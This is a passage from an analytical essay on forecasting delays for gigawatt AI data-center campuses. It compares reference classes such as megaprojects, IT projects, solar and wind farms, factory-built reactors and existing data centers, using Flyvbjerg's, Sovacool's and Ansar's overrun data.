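Dams also have a fat tail in Flyvbjerg's data, although a less extreme one. Flyvbjerg and Gardner class five project types as free of fat tails: wind power, solar power, fossil-fuel plants, transmission lines and roads. A project type without a fat tail can still be routinely late, so it doesn't follow that all five typically arrive on time and on budget, as Friedemann concludes. Fossil-fuel plants were late 76% of the time, and the average delay across the whole group was 36%, which matters for any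 campus that depends on a new gas plant.

### The power law in IT costs

The most careful work on the shape of these distributions is the 2022 study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues. They approached 367 firms, and 29 agreed to take part, including some consultancies with many clients. These firms supplied data on 2,739 projects, and freedom of information requests to the US government added 2,653 more. All the projects had finished between 2002 and 2014, and 4,677 had both an estimated and an actual cost.

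The researchers tested whether the high ratios of actual to estimated cost follow a power law. Under a power law, the chance that a project's ratio X exceeds some value x is

P(X > x) = (x ÷ x₀)^−(α − 1)

for projects that have already passed a threshold x₀. The exponent α sets how quickly the chance falls, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. The best-fitting threshold was 2, meaning twice the estimate, and 495 projects lay beyond it. Their ratios gave an exponent of 2.3. Each doubling of the ratio therefore cuts the chance by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Among projects that double their budget, roughly one in eight will reach ten times the budget.

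Two goodness-of-fit tests did not reject the power law (p = 0.18 and 0.27), which shows only that the data are compatible with it. A direct comparison with the lognormal distribution, the usual alternative, is more persuasive because it favored the power law with p below 0.001. The tail also looked similar for small, medium and large projects, so it was probably not an artifact of pooling projects of different sizes. But the median budget was $0.7 million and the largest was $594 million, far below the cost of a gigawatt campus.

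With an exponent α of 2.3, IT costs have a finite mean under this fit but no finite variance. The mean is the sum of each ratio x multiplied by its probability density, which falls as x^−2.3. The terms therefore shrink as x^−1.3, fast enough for the total to be finite. The variance uses x² instead of x, so its terms shrink only as x^−0.3 and the total grows without limit. In general, the mean is finite if α is above 2 and the variance is finite if α is above 3. Without a finite variance, the standard deviation of a sample will tend to keep rising as more projects are added, and a contingency set at "the mean plus two standard deviations" has no stable meaning.

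Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and write that the average IT overrun "does not exist". They base this on the far end of the tail, where the exponent falls below 2 for thresholds between about 7 and 19 times the estimate. This seems too strong. By their own fitted curve, only about 95 of the 495 projects should lie beyond seven times the estimate, and an exponent estimated from so few cases is uncertain. Real overruns also have a ceiling, because funders eventually stop paying. Even so, worse extremes will keep appearing as the sample grows. With an exponent of 2.3, a sample ten times as large should have a maximum about six times as high.

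### How fat are the tails in time?

The available evidence suggests that applying the 447% cost overrun for IT to a campus's opening date would badly exaggerate the risk of delay, because schedule overruns have thinner tails than cost overruns.

The IT study included schedules for 962 projects. They too fitted a power law, starting at 8% over the planned duration, but with an exponent of 3.3. Because the exponent is above 3, both the mean and the variance exist. The difference between the two distributions grows quickly at larger overruns. This table is calculated from the two exponents and covers only projects that have already reached twice their estimate.

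| Multiple of the estimate | Share exceeding it in cost | Share exceeding it in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 41% | 20% |
| 10 times | 12% | 2.5% |
| 20 times | 5% | 0.5% |

The schedule exponent is less reliable than the cost exponent because it is based on about a fifth as many projects and, at 3.3, is not far above the value at which the variance stops being finite. An earlier study cited by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that schedules for 106 software projects in one company followed a lognormal distribution, whose tail is eventually thinner than any power law's but still fatter than an exponential one. Even so, the average project in that company took twice as long as planned.

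*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* also describes the upper tail of nuclear schedule overruns as less fat than the tail for cost. For dams, the worst cost overrun in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data was 5,142%, and the worst schedule overrun was 402%. Six percent of the dams ran at least 127% over schedule, the threshold they use for a schedule outlier.

Of the same dams, 10% were cost outliers and 6% were schedule outliers, but only 2% were both. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 0.6%, so extreme delays were more common among cost outliers. Still, four out of five cost outliers had no extreme delay, perhaps because owners can often reduce delays by paying for overtime or a second supplier. The owners of AI campuses are rich and in a hurry, so they may do this more than a dam authority would.

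Schedule data also understate the risk of extreme delays because they leave out abandoned projects. Companies and governments have cancelled or suspended about 90 nuclear plants after construction began, roughly 12% of all those started. Some of the worst delays in nuclear power probably occurred at these plants.

### Why some projects get out of hand

Whether any of these numbers should apply to an AI campus depends on what caused them. Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute nuclear power's poor record to several features of the plants, some of which an AI campus shares.

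A reactor is a bespoke design, with a huge number of parts and systems made for that plant that all have to work together. Most of what an AI campus buys is more standard. Suppliers make its servers and networking equipment in series, and the buildings on a site resemble one another. The power supply is the main exception, because every campus needs its own permits, substation and route for lines or pipes. A standard building can also become a custom one if the tenant switches to hotter chips after the builder has ordered the cooling equipment.

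Reactors differ, so their builders get little practice, and they can't run half a reactor to find and correct design problems. Flyvbjerg and Gardner describe "negative learning", in which each new discovery makes the job look harder and more expensive. Their counterexample is the Empire State Building, whose designers kept the floors so similar that crews in effect built 102 one-story buildings. An AI campus is much closer to the Empire State Building than to a reactor, because a crew that has fitted out one hall can do the next one faster, and large developers carry the experience to other sites. That experience helps less when they face a new utility or a hostile county board.

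The nuclear data only weakly support this explanation. In Oxford Global Projects' annex, first-of-a-kind reactors had significantly smaller schedule overruns than repeats, the opposite of what one would expect. Perhaps planners allowed more time for an unfamiliar design. But the comparison includes only five first-of-a-kind reactors, too few for a reliable estimate according to the annex.

Long projects also spend more time exposed to shocks such as elections, recessions and wars. Flyvbjerg and Gardner compare a project's duration to an open window that lets trouble in. If a serious shock has a 5% chance of striking in any year, a two-year build has about a 10% chance of meeting one, while the average dam, at a little over eight years, has a 35% chance. The campus therefore has an advantage if it is built quickly. Counted from the land purchase, however, the project may take four years or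 more, and at four years the chance is about 19%. Delays also increase the risk of further delays, because a late project stays exposed for longer.

A nuclear plant also produces nothing until it is complete. Interest builds up for years with no revenue, and a problem in one system can keep the whole plant idle. In an extreme case, workers finished building Japan's Monju reactor in 1995, after almost ten years, but a fire soon shut it down. The government closed it for good in 2016, after spending $12 billion.

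An AI campus opens in phases, so its first building can earn money while crews are still working on the last. A reactor is therefore mostly a poor comparison for forecasting when a campus will first operate. The comparison is somewhat better if the customer wants a single cluster that spans the whole campus, because half of that cluster, though still useful, may not be able to do the planned training run.

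### Tightly linked tasks

AI data centers most resemble megaprojects in that one late task can hold up others. Flyvbjerg's team studied this problem when the planners of High Speed 2, a British railway, asked for a forecast. The team found that the worst overruns in high-speed rail were caused by about a dozen ordinary risks, such as archaeology, late design changes and contractor bankruptcy, rather than by earthquakes or terrorist attacks. These risks had struck in combination on projects already under strain. Early delays in procurement and political decisions were associated with the worst outcomes. Project leaders tended to dismiss these delays because they thought they had time to catch up, but the earlier a delay occurs, the more remaining work it can disrupt.

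This should worry a campus builder who is still waiting for switchgear or a permit. Seven buildings that share one substation may look like separate projects, but none of them can run at full power until the substation does. The average record of finished buildings is little help in estimating that risk. A developer can reduce this dependence on the substation with temporary on-site generators, as at Abilene, but the generators need their own fuel, permits and delivery dates.

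Flyvbjerg and colleagues tried to show that links of this kind can produce a power law. They simulated IT systems with 300 components, of which 148 affected no others. One had 75 others depending on it, another had 25, and the remaining 150 had between one and five each. In each run, one randomly chosen component exceeded its original cost by up to 280 times that amount. The overrun then spread at full strength to every component that depended on the first, directly or indirectly. After 5,000 runs, a power law with an exponent of 2.5 could describe the tail of the project totals.

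The match with the real exponent of 2.3 is less impressive than it looks. The simulated power law starts at about 29 times the budget, whereas the real one starts at twice the budget. The researchers also chose the number of highly connected components, guided by earlier studies of IT systems, and had no evidence on how strongly overruns spread. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism on actual projects. The simulation makes it plausible that a few heavily shared parts cause the worst outcomes, and a campus has such parts, but it provides no basis for choosing an exponent for a campus.

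### Is starting up a cluster an IT project?

The IT study's sample consisted largely of projects unlike an AI campus, even though a campus's product is a giant computer. The most common types were systems for managing supply chains, business resources and staff. A company installing one of these has to connect it to older software, move its data across and change how people work. Requirements often shift along the way, and unplanned links between components appear.

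Commissioning a cluster is similar in some ways. Faults may show up only when all the servers run together, and a weakness in the network or cooling can affect a large area. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite earlier research that found interdependent modules caused delays during testing and integration, the last stage of a campus build.

But the people building a cluster know what they are building before they start. They usually have a supplier's reference design and often a similar cluster running elsewhere. They can replace a faulty server or leave it switched off, which is seldom possible with the payroll module of a company-wide system. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, which would be remarkable if cluster schedules behaved like those of corporate software projects.

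Commissioning is also short, which limits the delay it can cause. It takes up only part of the 150 days that Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and first operation, but this estimate treats all 150 days as an IT project. Of the IT projects that ran more than 8% late, the fitted schedule curve implies that about 24% took at least twice as long as planned and 10% at least three times as long. Doubling the 150 days would add five months to a two-year campus, an overrun of 21%. Tripling it would add ten months, or 41%. Either delay would matter to a tenant, but even the longer one is close to the median overrun for a pressurized water reactor. The IT class is useful for forecasting the last few months, but using it for the entire campus would apply the risks of software to two years of mostly construction and electrical work.

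### Disputes over the database

Nearly all of these figures come from data that Flyvbjerg and Flyvbjerg's associates collected, so their faults would affect the whole class.

The database may contain an unrepresentative selection of projects. Only 8% of the firms that the IT researchers approached agreed to take part. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that firms which track their results and are willing to share them probably manage projects better than others do, so typical results are likely to be worse. They add that including terminated projects, which their sample leaves out, would also have made the results look worse. Both points are reasonable guesses about the direction of the error, but neither establishes its size. For the wider database, Flyvbjerg told the energy analyst Michael Barnard that the team examines each project's accounts in detail and drops any project whose accounts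 it can't make sense of. This keeps out bad data, but it may also exclude badly run projects if their records are poor.

Inside Climate News points out that the database includes only finished projects, so in early 2023 it still had no entry for the long-overdue Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia. The slowest recent projects are therefore the most likely to be missing.

Critics can also object to the baseline. Flyvbjerg and Gardner measure cost from the final investment decision, the latest baseline possible, and leave out inflation. They defend this as conservative because an earlier baseline would make overruns larger, sometimes several times larger. That is a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, but a forecaster who has only an early announcement still needs to know how much larger the overrun would be from that point.

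A more serious problem is that the full database is not public, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis or build their own class from it. Published means also change between versions. Dams had a mean cost overrun of 96% in the 2019 report and 75% in the 2023 book, and fossil-fuel plants went from 31% to 16%. The change for dams may simply reflect the removal of one outlier. The 2019 sample included the Visegrad project, which had an overrun of 5,142%, and the mean for the other 268 dams was about 77%. But readers can't check whether Visegrad is still in the sample. The published method sections help somewhat, and a postdoctoral researcher independently audited the data collection for the IT study. Researchers at Boston University have compiled a separate set of 662 energy projects, which likewise shows less risk of delay for wind and solar.

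Researchers disagree most sharply about whether megaproject performance has improved. Flyvbjerg has written that it has not improved in 70 years, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier report that overruns on dams stayed constant for 60 years. Critics answer that nuclear construction did improve. Of the more than 600 commercial reactors connected to the grid between 1951 and 2020, 84% took less than nine years to build and only 3% took more than 15. Among those begun after 1987, only two took longer than ten years.

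These figures measure how long construction took, but the dispute is about missed schedules. A reactor that takes eight years instead of a planned five is 60% late and still counts among the 84%. The sample also stops in 2020 and includes only reactors connected to the grid, so a slow one begun in 2010 might not appear. About two thirds of the reactors begun since 2000 are in China and Russia, so some of the improvement may reflect a change in who was building.

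Oxford Global Projects found the opposite trend, with larger schedule overruns for reactors that opened in the 1980s than for earlier ones, and larger overruns still from the 1990s on. But sorting by opening date makes recent projects look too bad, because slow projects open later. If two utilities start identical reactors in 1975 and one takes six years while the other takes twenty, the quick one counts toward the 1980s and the slow one toward the 1990s, so performance seems to get worse. Sorting by starting date has the reverse problem and makes recent projects look too good. A fair test would follow every reactor begun in a given year, including the cancelled ones, and compare each with its original schedule.

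The critics' account of the slowest reactors is more useful to a forecaster than the argument over trends. Of the nineteen that took more than 15 years, eight were Soviet designs begun between 1981 and 1986, shortly before the Soviet Union fell apart. The five American ones all began before 1974 and ran into the oil crisis and high interest rates, and three in Latin America met the debt crisis of the 1980s. In 1979 the US Congressional Budget Office traced the longest American delays to trouble raising money and to unexpected falls in electricity demand, which meant that some owners no longer needed their plants so soon.

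If so, 121 reactors provide less information than 121 independent projects would, since many of the worst delays have a common source. AI campuses also share sources of delay, since they compete for the same transformers and depend on the same investors, and their owners could all slow down if demand for computing fell. Someone forecasting ten campuses should expect the bad delays to occur together, even if each one is unlikely.

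## Candidate class two: solar farms and factory-built plant

Solar farms have the best record of any project type in Flyvbjerg's data, with no schedule overrun on average. Their builders fix thousands of identical panels to identical frames, and a gigawatt campus also consists largely of repeated, factory-made equipment. If solar farms finish on time because of this repetition, the owner of a campus can hope for a similar result. But solar farms have other advantages that a campus may not share.

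### How repetition could prevent long delays

A module is a unit whose parts depend heavily on one another but only weakly on the parts of other units. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) takes this definition from the management scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark. A problem inside a module therefore mostly stays there. *Make Megaprojects More Modular* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) advises project leaders to ask "What's our LEGO?", meaning the small unit they can build repeatedly.

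Repetition saves design work. Between 1995 and 2003, Madrid added 76 stations to its subway, all to the same plain design. According to Flyvbjerg, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Holding Down Costs of Megaprojects* (2021), the subway's president, Manuel Melis Maynar, allowed no signature architecture and no new technology. Madrid opened 131 kilometers of line in two stages of four years each, about twice the usual speed.

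Crews also get faster with practice. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labor needed to build one more aircraft fell by 20% each time total production doubled. This learning rate is typically between 5% and 30% in other industries, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues. At Wright's rate, the seventh hall on a campus would need about 53% as much labor as the first, and at a 5% rate it would need 87%. Seven halls contain fewer than three doublings, so a builder needs experience from other sites to learn more than that. Saving labor may not shorten the schedule, because a faster crew still has to wait for a late transformer.

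Factories offer better working conditions than building sites. Wind turbine makers originally built their machines outdoors, then moved the work inside, where they could control it. Flyvbjerg (2021) writes in *Four Ways to Scale Up* that a wind or solar farm now has an "assembly site" instead of a construction site. The time savings can be modest, though. In Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*, a manager at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell describes 18 prefabricated pipe racks for two natural gas facilities. The racks saved the site crews some weeks of work, which is little compared with a permit that takes years.

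Identical units also let crews work in parallel. Madrid's planners calculated that one boring machine could dig three to six kilometers of tunnel in 200 to 400 days, then hired enough machines to meet their deadline, at times running six at once. But parallel work limits learning, because a crew that starts the seventh data hall on the same day as the first can't benefit from the first crew's mistakes. Madrid's tunnelers reduced this problem partly by meeting in tapas bars to compare notes.

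The last advantage is that a finished unit can be useful while the rest is under construction. Tesla planned its Nevada battery factory as 21 blocks, each able to operate once complete. Construction began in late 2014, and the first portion was in production by the third quarter of 2015. Modularity brought first operation forward, but the whole factory was still unfinished when Flyvbjerg (2023) described it, about eight years after construction began.

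When each unit is useful on its own, a project with a spare unit can also meet its deadline even if one unit is late. Suppose a campus needs a gigawatt by its deadline and each building can draw 147 megawatts, as at Abilene. Suppose also that each building has an independent 10% chance of missing the deadline. An owner with seven buildings needs all of them on time, which has a 0.9^7, or 48%, chance of happening. An owner with eight can meet the deadline with one building late, which raises the chance to 81%. If all eight depend on a single substation that has its own 10% chance of being late, the chance drops to 73%, and adding more buildings can't raise it above 90%.

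A solar farm gains more from spare units than a campus does because its units are so small. Its owner can lose a few hundred panels and still deliver nearly all the promised power.

### Testing the argument on costs

Flyvbjerg and colleagues used cost data on 11,011 projects of 23 types to test whether modular projects have thinner tails. They call solar farms, wind farms, transmission lines and pipelines "modular natives" because the basic unit of each was modular from the start, and they compared these four types with all the others.

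| | Modular natives | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 612 | 10,399 |
| Mean cost overrun | 12% | 54% |
| Share more than 50% over budget | 8.3% | 18.7% |
| Tail exponent | 2.63 | 0.97 |

Adding 1 to each exponent makes it comparable with those in the IT study, which used a different convention. Modular natives then exceed the thresholds for a finite mean and variance, while other projects exceed neither. Each doubling of the ratio cuts the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about six for modular natives and two for other projects. The power law for modular natives, whose exponent was 2.63 before adding 1, still has a fat tail, but a much less dangerous one.

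The comparison is weaker than it looks. There is no accepted measure of how modular a project is, so the researchers ranked project types by mean overrun and classed the four with the smallest as modular natives. They explain what the basic unit of each type is, but choosing the types this way guaranteed that they would show smaller overruns than the rest. The test also largely compares pipelines with IT systems, since pipelines make up 437 of the 612 modular natives and IT systems make up just over half of the other projects.

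Solar power hardly affects the result, since the sample contains only 41 solar farms. One of them went more than 50% over budget. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of solar farms with such overruns runs up to about 13%, which is above the 10% figure for roads. Large overruns on solar farms may be as rare as Flyvbjerg thinks, but the sample is too small to establish that.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also list data centers among the modular natives they would like more data on, and their 23 project types don't include data centers. In 2021, Flyvbjerg had already grouped server farms with solar farms as things an owner can enlarge by adding units. Owners can do this, but it doesn't follow that the units arrive on time.

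*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares two organizations in the same industry: NASA, which custom-builds its missions, and SpaceX, which follows a "platform" strategy. A platform builder reuses a design, adds functions to it, absorbs new research into it and upgrades it part by part. SpaceX took an average of 49 months from the decision to build to the first successful launch, while NASA took 82. The mean cost overrun was 1.1% for 16 SpaceX missions and 90% for 118 NASA missions.

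The cost comparison isn't a fair test of forecasting. For NASA, Ansar and Flyvbjerg start from the agency's estimate when it decided to build. For SpaceX, they compare the company's bid with what its customers finally paid. Many customers had fixed-price contracts, which keep their bills near the bid even if the supplier's costs double. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge the mismatch and reply that SpaceX could not have stayed solvent while underpricing its launches tenfold. That is a good defense of the claim that SpaceX was cheaper, but it doesn't show that SpaceX predicted its own costs well.

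The time comparison avoids the pricing problem, but it measures speed rather than lateness. A project that takes 49 months is still late if its owner promised it in 36. The comparison does suggest that repetition can speed up work on complicated machines, which is encouraging for anyone building a data-center campus.

### Delays in 662 energy projects

The Boston University study led by Benjamin Sovacool provides better evidence on schedules. The researchers compared planned and actual costs and construction times for 662 energy projects built in 83 countries between 1936 and 2024. The projects were of ten types, from coal plants and reactors to hydrogen production. The sample excludes power plants of one megawatt or less and transmission lines of 10 kilometers or less. In the table, the delays in months come from pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest,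 say US researchers* (2025), and the percentages come from Power Magazine.

| Project type | Mean delay | Mean schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 35 months | 64% |
| Hydroelectric | 27 months | Not available |
| Geothermal | 11 months | 59% |
| Solar panels | About one month, if late | Near zero |
| Transmission lines | About one month, if late | Not available |

The nuclear and hydroelectric figures are close to those in Flyvbjerg's data, although the two collections may well share some projects.

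Relative to their planned schedules, geothermal plants ran surprisingly close to as late as nuclear plants. The mean delay was 11 months for geothermal and 35 for nuclear, but dividing each by its mean overrun gives rough planned durations of 19 and 55 months. The geothermal schedule is about as long as the one expected for an AI campus. Part of the reason for the delays may be that geothermal builders have to drill into rock that nobody has seen. A short schedule offers limited protection against delay if part of the job depends on site conditions.

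Hurley, announcing this study for the university, and Power Magazine both give 40% as the average cost overrun for energy projects, so a forecaster shouldn't apply the figure to a schedule. pv magazine instead reports that the projects take 40% longer than planned.

The researchers also found that the risk of cost overruns rose significantly for projects above 1,561 megawatts. Hanee Ryu, the study's second author, suggests that smaller, modular renewable projects might therefore carry less financial risk. Several planned AI campuses exceed 1,561 megawatts, but the threshold doesn't transfer to them directly because it concerns cost rather than schedule, and because it refers to power generated, while a campus's megawatts measure power consumed. Cost is a better measure of the difference in scale. A campus with a gigawatt of IT power costs around 18 times as much as the average project in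 the study, which cost about $2 billion.

### Modularity, small size or simple technology?

Solar farms are modular, but they also use simple technology, and most of those in the historical record are small. Any of these three traits could explain why they tend to finish on schedule.

Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent's earlier study, *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns* (2014), covered 401 electricity projects. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, the mean capacity was 39 megawatts for solar farms, 35 for wind farms, 987 for nuclear plants and 1,865 for dams. A gigawatt campus is about 25 times the size of the average solar farm. If the later study also included few large solar or wind farms, its 1,561-megawatt threshold may partly separate dams and reactors from everything else.

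Within each technology, however, larger projects had worse cost overruns only for dams. Nuclear plants went over budget at any size, while larger solar farms, wind farms and transmission projects had smaller overruns than small ones. This is evidence against size as the main explanation, at least for cost. Geothermal plants are further evidence against it, since they are usually much smaller than reactors but ran almost as late relative to their planned schedules.

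Costs are a poor guide to solar schedules, though. In the 2014 study, solar farms with longer delays had lower costs, probably because panel prices were falling so fast that late builders paid less. A developer could therefore finish a year late and under budget. Some of solar power's excellent cost record may come from falling panel prices rather than modularity.

Comparing wind farms with solar farms helps to separate the effect of modularity from that of simplicity. Both consist of repeated, factory-made units, but a turbine is much more complicated than a panel and needs a heavy foundation and a large crane. In Flyvbjerg's data, 64% of wind projects finished late, with a mean schedule overrun of 22%. Something other than modularity must account for most of the gap between wind and solar, plausibly the difficulty of making and installing each unit.

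A hall of liquid-cooled servers is more like a wind turbine than a solar panel, so a forecaster who wants a modular reference class for AI campuses should probably start with wind farms. Their average schedule overrun would add about five months to a 24-month plan.

Large modular projects can be quick. Flyvbjerg describes the London Array, an offshore wind farm with 175 turbines and a capacity of 630 megawatts. It cost $3 billion, produced its first electricity 19 months after construction began, and was fully operational after 25 months. Builders later put up the slightly larger Walney extension in less than a year. But Flyvbjerg chose these farms as examples of success, so they don't show how often large modular projects are built this quickly.

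### Factory-made reactors that ran late

The AP1000 reactor shows that factory production isn't enough to keep a project on schedule. Westinghouse designed it to be simpler than its predecessors, with sections made in factories and assembled on site. American utilities began building four, two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina.

Construction of the first reactor at both the Vogtle and Summer plants began in March 2013, according to Flyvbjerg. Three months later, Vogtle's first unit was 14 months behind schedule. In 2014, Summer's owners announced a one-year delay and $1.2 billion in extra costs, mainly because the factories delivered their sections late. Delays had moved to the factories along with the work, and crews on site had to wait for the parts.

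Contractors on the Vogtle site also installed 1,200 tons of reinforcing steel that didn't match the approved design, and amending the license took seven and a half months. American companies had built almost no reactors in decades and lacked the expertise and equipment. They sent some of the work abroad, which caused further overruns.

Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and a few months later the Summer plant's owners abandoned both of their half-finished reactors. Vogtle's owners kept building, and in 2018 they planned to open their two units in November 2021 and November 2022. The units entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, which was 20 and 17 months later than the 2018 plan and about seven years later than first promised.

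The AP1000 had factory-made sections but few of the other advantages of a modular project. With only four reactors, there was little repetition, and construction of the first reactor at each of the two plants began in the same month, so neither crew could learn from the other. The work was also new to the factories, and a mostly built reactor generates no electricity.

Later AP1000s could cost up to 45% less to build, before interest, once the designs are complete, suppliers are stable and workers have experience, according to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology projection cited by Power Magazine. Those savings would come only after the difficult first builds. Flyvbjerg expects the same pattern from small modular reactors, whose makers hope to produce whole reactors in series. He told Inside Climate News that it was "completely unclear" whether they would work out.

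For an AI campus, the closest parallel is a power or cooling unit a supplier is making for the first time. The number of identical units the supplier has already delivered is much more informative than the word "prefabricated" in a developer's announcement.

### What the solar record leaves out

American solar developers have recently been less punctual than the historical averages suggest. The US Energy Information Administration's *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025) found that projects representing about 20% of planned solar capacity reported a delay in the third quarter of 2025. The share was 25% a year earlier and about 10% in 2020, according to Axios (2025). A project that reports no delay in one quarter may report one in the next, so the share that eventually finishes late could be higher.

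The shortfall was moderate across the whole industry. In 2024, a record year, developers added about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, 86% of the 36 gigawatts they had forecast (Utility Dive, 2025).

A larger problem is that most studies measure schedules from the owner's decision to build or the start of construction. By then, a solar developer has usually spent years waiting for permission to connect to the grid. US grid operators study each proposed power plant to find out what new equipment the grid would need and how much the developer should pay for it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) compiles data on the interconnection queue, the group of plants going through this process.

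Power Magazine, citing the laboratory, reports that solar and wind projects wait five years or more, up from two in 2008. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association that campaigns for faster connections, gives a median of 60 months for all projects in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005. The laboratory counts from the developer's request to commercial operation, so its figure includes construction. But a solar farm often takes only about a year to build, so most of the five years goes to studies, permits and negotiations.

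An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. A solar developer expects two years of waiting and one year of construction. The wait lasts four years and construction takes 13 months. Measured from the start of construction, the project is one month late, an overrun of 8%. Measured from the request to connect, it takes 61 months instead of 36, an overrun of 69%, which is slightly worse than the average nuclear reactor in Flyvbjerg's data. (The reactors would look worse too if their clocks started earlier.)

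Lawsuits can add more time before construction. Power Magazine cites an estimate by Resources for the Future, a research organization, that nearly a third of solar projects that complete a federal environmental review end up in court, which delays them by an average of 4.2 years. In March 2026 a clean-energy trade group counted 59 gigawatts of delayed US projects, with an average delay of 19 months. Bloomberg Government's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026) lists long connection times among the causes. The group has an interest in publicizing such delays, and its figure covers only delayed projects. Still, 19 months is much longer than the one-month average delay among late solar farms in the Boston University study.

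Records of finished solar farms also omit projects that never left the queue. Voronoi, a website that publishes data graphics, gives a completion rate of 19%, citing the laboratory. Developers often apply for several sites and build on one, so this rate doesn't mean that four out of five serious solar projects fail. But a reader of an early announcement can't always tell which site the developer will build on.

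Connection times may now be improving. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 733 gigawatts of proposed generation in 2025 and that the process sped up in the first half of 2026. The company helps compile the laboratory's data.

These waiting times are not forecasts for an AI campus, which usually joins the grid as a customer and goes through a different process. A campus with its own generators may avoid the wait at first. Solar farms are still relevant because they can be almost perfectly modular on their own land and yet wait years to connect to a grid that someone else owns. A forecaster who applies solar power's zero overrun to a campus without a power agreement is assuming that the hardest part, securing power, is already done.

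### A checklist for AI campuses

The solar farms and the AP1000 suggest which features a project needs before a forecaster can treat it as modular. The ratings below are for a typical gigawatt campus, and a particular site may rate higher or lower.

| Feature | AI campus | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units | Yes | Halls on one site usually share a design, although there are far fewer of them than panels on a solar farm |
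| Experienced factories | Mostly | Suppliers make servers in series, but prefabricated power and cooling units earn this mark only if the supplier has already delivered the same model |
| Learning between units | Partly | Crews can take lessons from one hall to the next, unless all the halls start together |
| Useful before completion | Yes | The first building can run while others go up, unless the tenant needs one cluster across the whole site |
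| A design that stays fixed | No | A new chip generation can change the power and cooling that a hall needs |
| Little dependence on the site | No | Each campus needs its own permits, its own substation and its own route for lines or pipes |

A campus owner has more reason to give up the fixed design than any other feature. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, so at least one will normally come out during a two-year build. The owner can keep the original design and install older chips, or redesign the halls and risk a delay. Melis could ban new technology from the Madrid subway because passengers only wanted a train, but an AI company often builds a campus to get the newest chips.

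Owners in a hurry may also start construction before the design is complete. Flyvbjerg warns against this. He calls building a custom design at high speed "forced scale-up", which tends to produce poor quality. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that fast construction reduces risk but that cutting planning short leads to failure. A rushed campus can therefore look like a modular project from outside, with identical shells going up every few weeks, while engineers are still deciding what will go inside them.

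One late substation can hold up every hall, so a campus with four good marks out of six can still finish late, and the number of good marks can't be used as a forecast. It makes more sense to use the modular record for the halls and the equipment inside them, and to look for a different record for the power supply.

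## Candidate class three: data centers already built

Reactors and solar farms are only stand-ins for data centers, which companies have been building for decades. A forecaster might still borrow another industry's record for two reasons. First, the record for data centers is hard to get. Owners announce opening dates but seldom publish the schedules behind them, and many of the people who have seen a lot of schedules sell software or forecasts based on them. Second, almost none of the finished data centers are anywhere near a gigawatt.

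### On budget but late

The most useful averages come from Atif Ansar, the Oxford researcher who compared SpaceX with NASA. In Telecom Ramblings' *Foresight's Dr. Atif Ansar on AI in Data Center Construction* (2025), he said that data centers completed by 2022 ran 34% over schedule and 6% over budget on average. His slides, based on a database as of July 2023, show the same averages. They also show that projects took 1.3 years on average, 7 in 10 finished late, and half went over budget. None had an extreme cost overrun, whereas 5% to 18% of projects did in seven other categories, including dams, railways and IT.

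Data centers look like modular builds in their cost overruns but more like fossil-fuel power plants in their delays. In Flyvbjerg's data, their 6% cost overrun falls between solar power's 1% and wind power's 13%. Fossil-fuel plants ran 36% late on average, and 76% of them missed their dates. A forecaster who used only the cost figures would group data centers with solar farms and expect them to open on time.

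Factory-made equipment could produce this split. A supplier may keep to its quoted price for a transformer but deliver it five months late, which adds little to the project's cost but keeps the building from opening. The split also casts some doubt on the idea that rich owners spend money to avoid delays. If they usually managed to, data centers would tend to run over budget and finish on time, rather than the reverse.

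A delay can be harmful even when the cost overrun is small, because construction budgets leave out lost income. Ansar told Fierce Network (*Optimism could kill the data center boom*) that a three-month delay can wipe out a data center's net present value, even if the building then operates for ten years.

The absence of extreme cost overruns is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ansar doesn't say how many data centers were in the sample. If there were 50, and the true rate of extreme overruns were nearly 6%, the sample would still contain none about one time in twenty. Ansar also gives no figure for extreme delays. The record of dams showed that extreme delays often occur without extreme cost overruns, so the absence of extreme overruns doesn't rule out a fat tail in delays.

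### Seven in ten or nine in ten?

By 2025 Ansar was telling interviewers that nine out of ten data centers were late, by an average of 34%. Ansar probably paired a recent share with an older average. If seven in ten projects are late, the rest finish exactly on time and the overall mean is 34%, the late ones must average 49%. With nine in ten late and the same mean, the late ones would average only 38%, so delays would have become more common but shorter. Yet Ansar said in the Telecom Ramblings interview that results had got worse for projects completed in 2023 and 2024. If the 34% is indeed the older average, the current average overrun is higher, but Ansar hasn't published it.

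Ansar also said that a two-year data center becomes a three-year one. That fits the average late project under the older figures, where a 49% overrun turns 24 months into almost 36. A 34% overrun would turn 24 months into 32.

Ansar has a financial interest as co-founder and chair of Foresight, whose software tracks construction schedules, and said that the company serves almost one in five data center operators. Fierce Network reports that data centers make up around 40% of Foresight's business and that the company trained its models on confidential information from private equity firms that finance data centers. Foresight's customers can also refuse to share their data. It isn't obvious which way this selection biases the averages. Firms that buy scheduling software may have had trouble with schedules, or they may be better organized than other firms.

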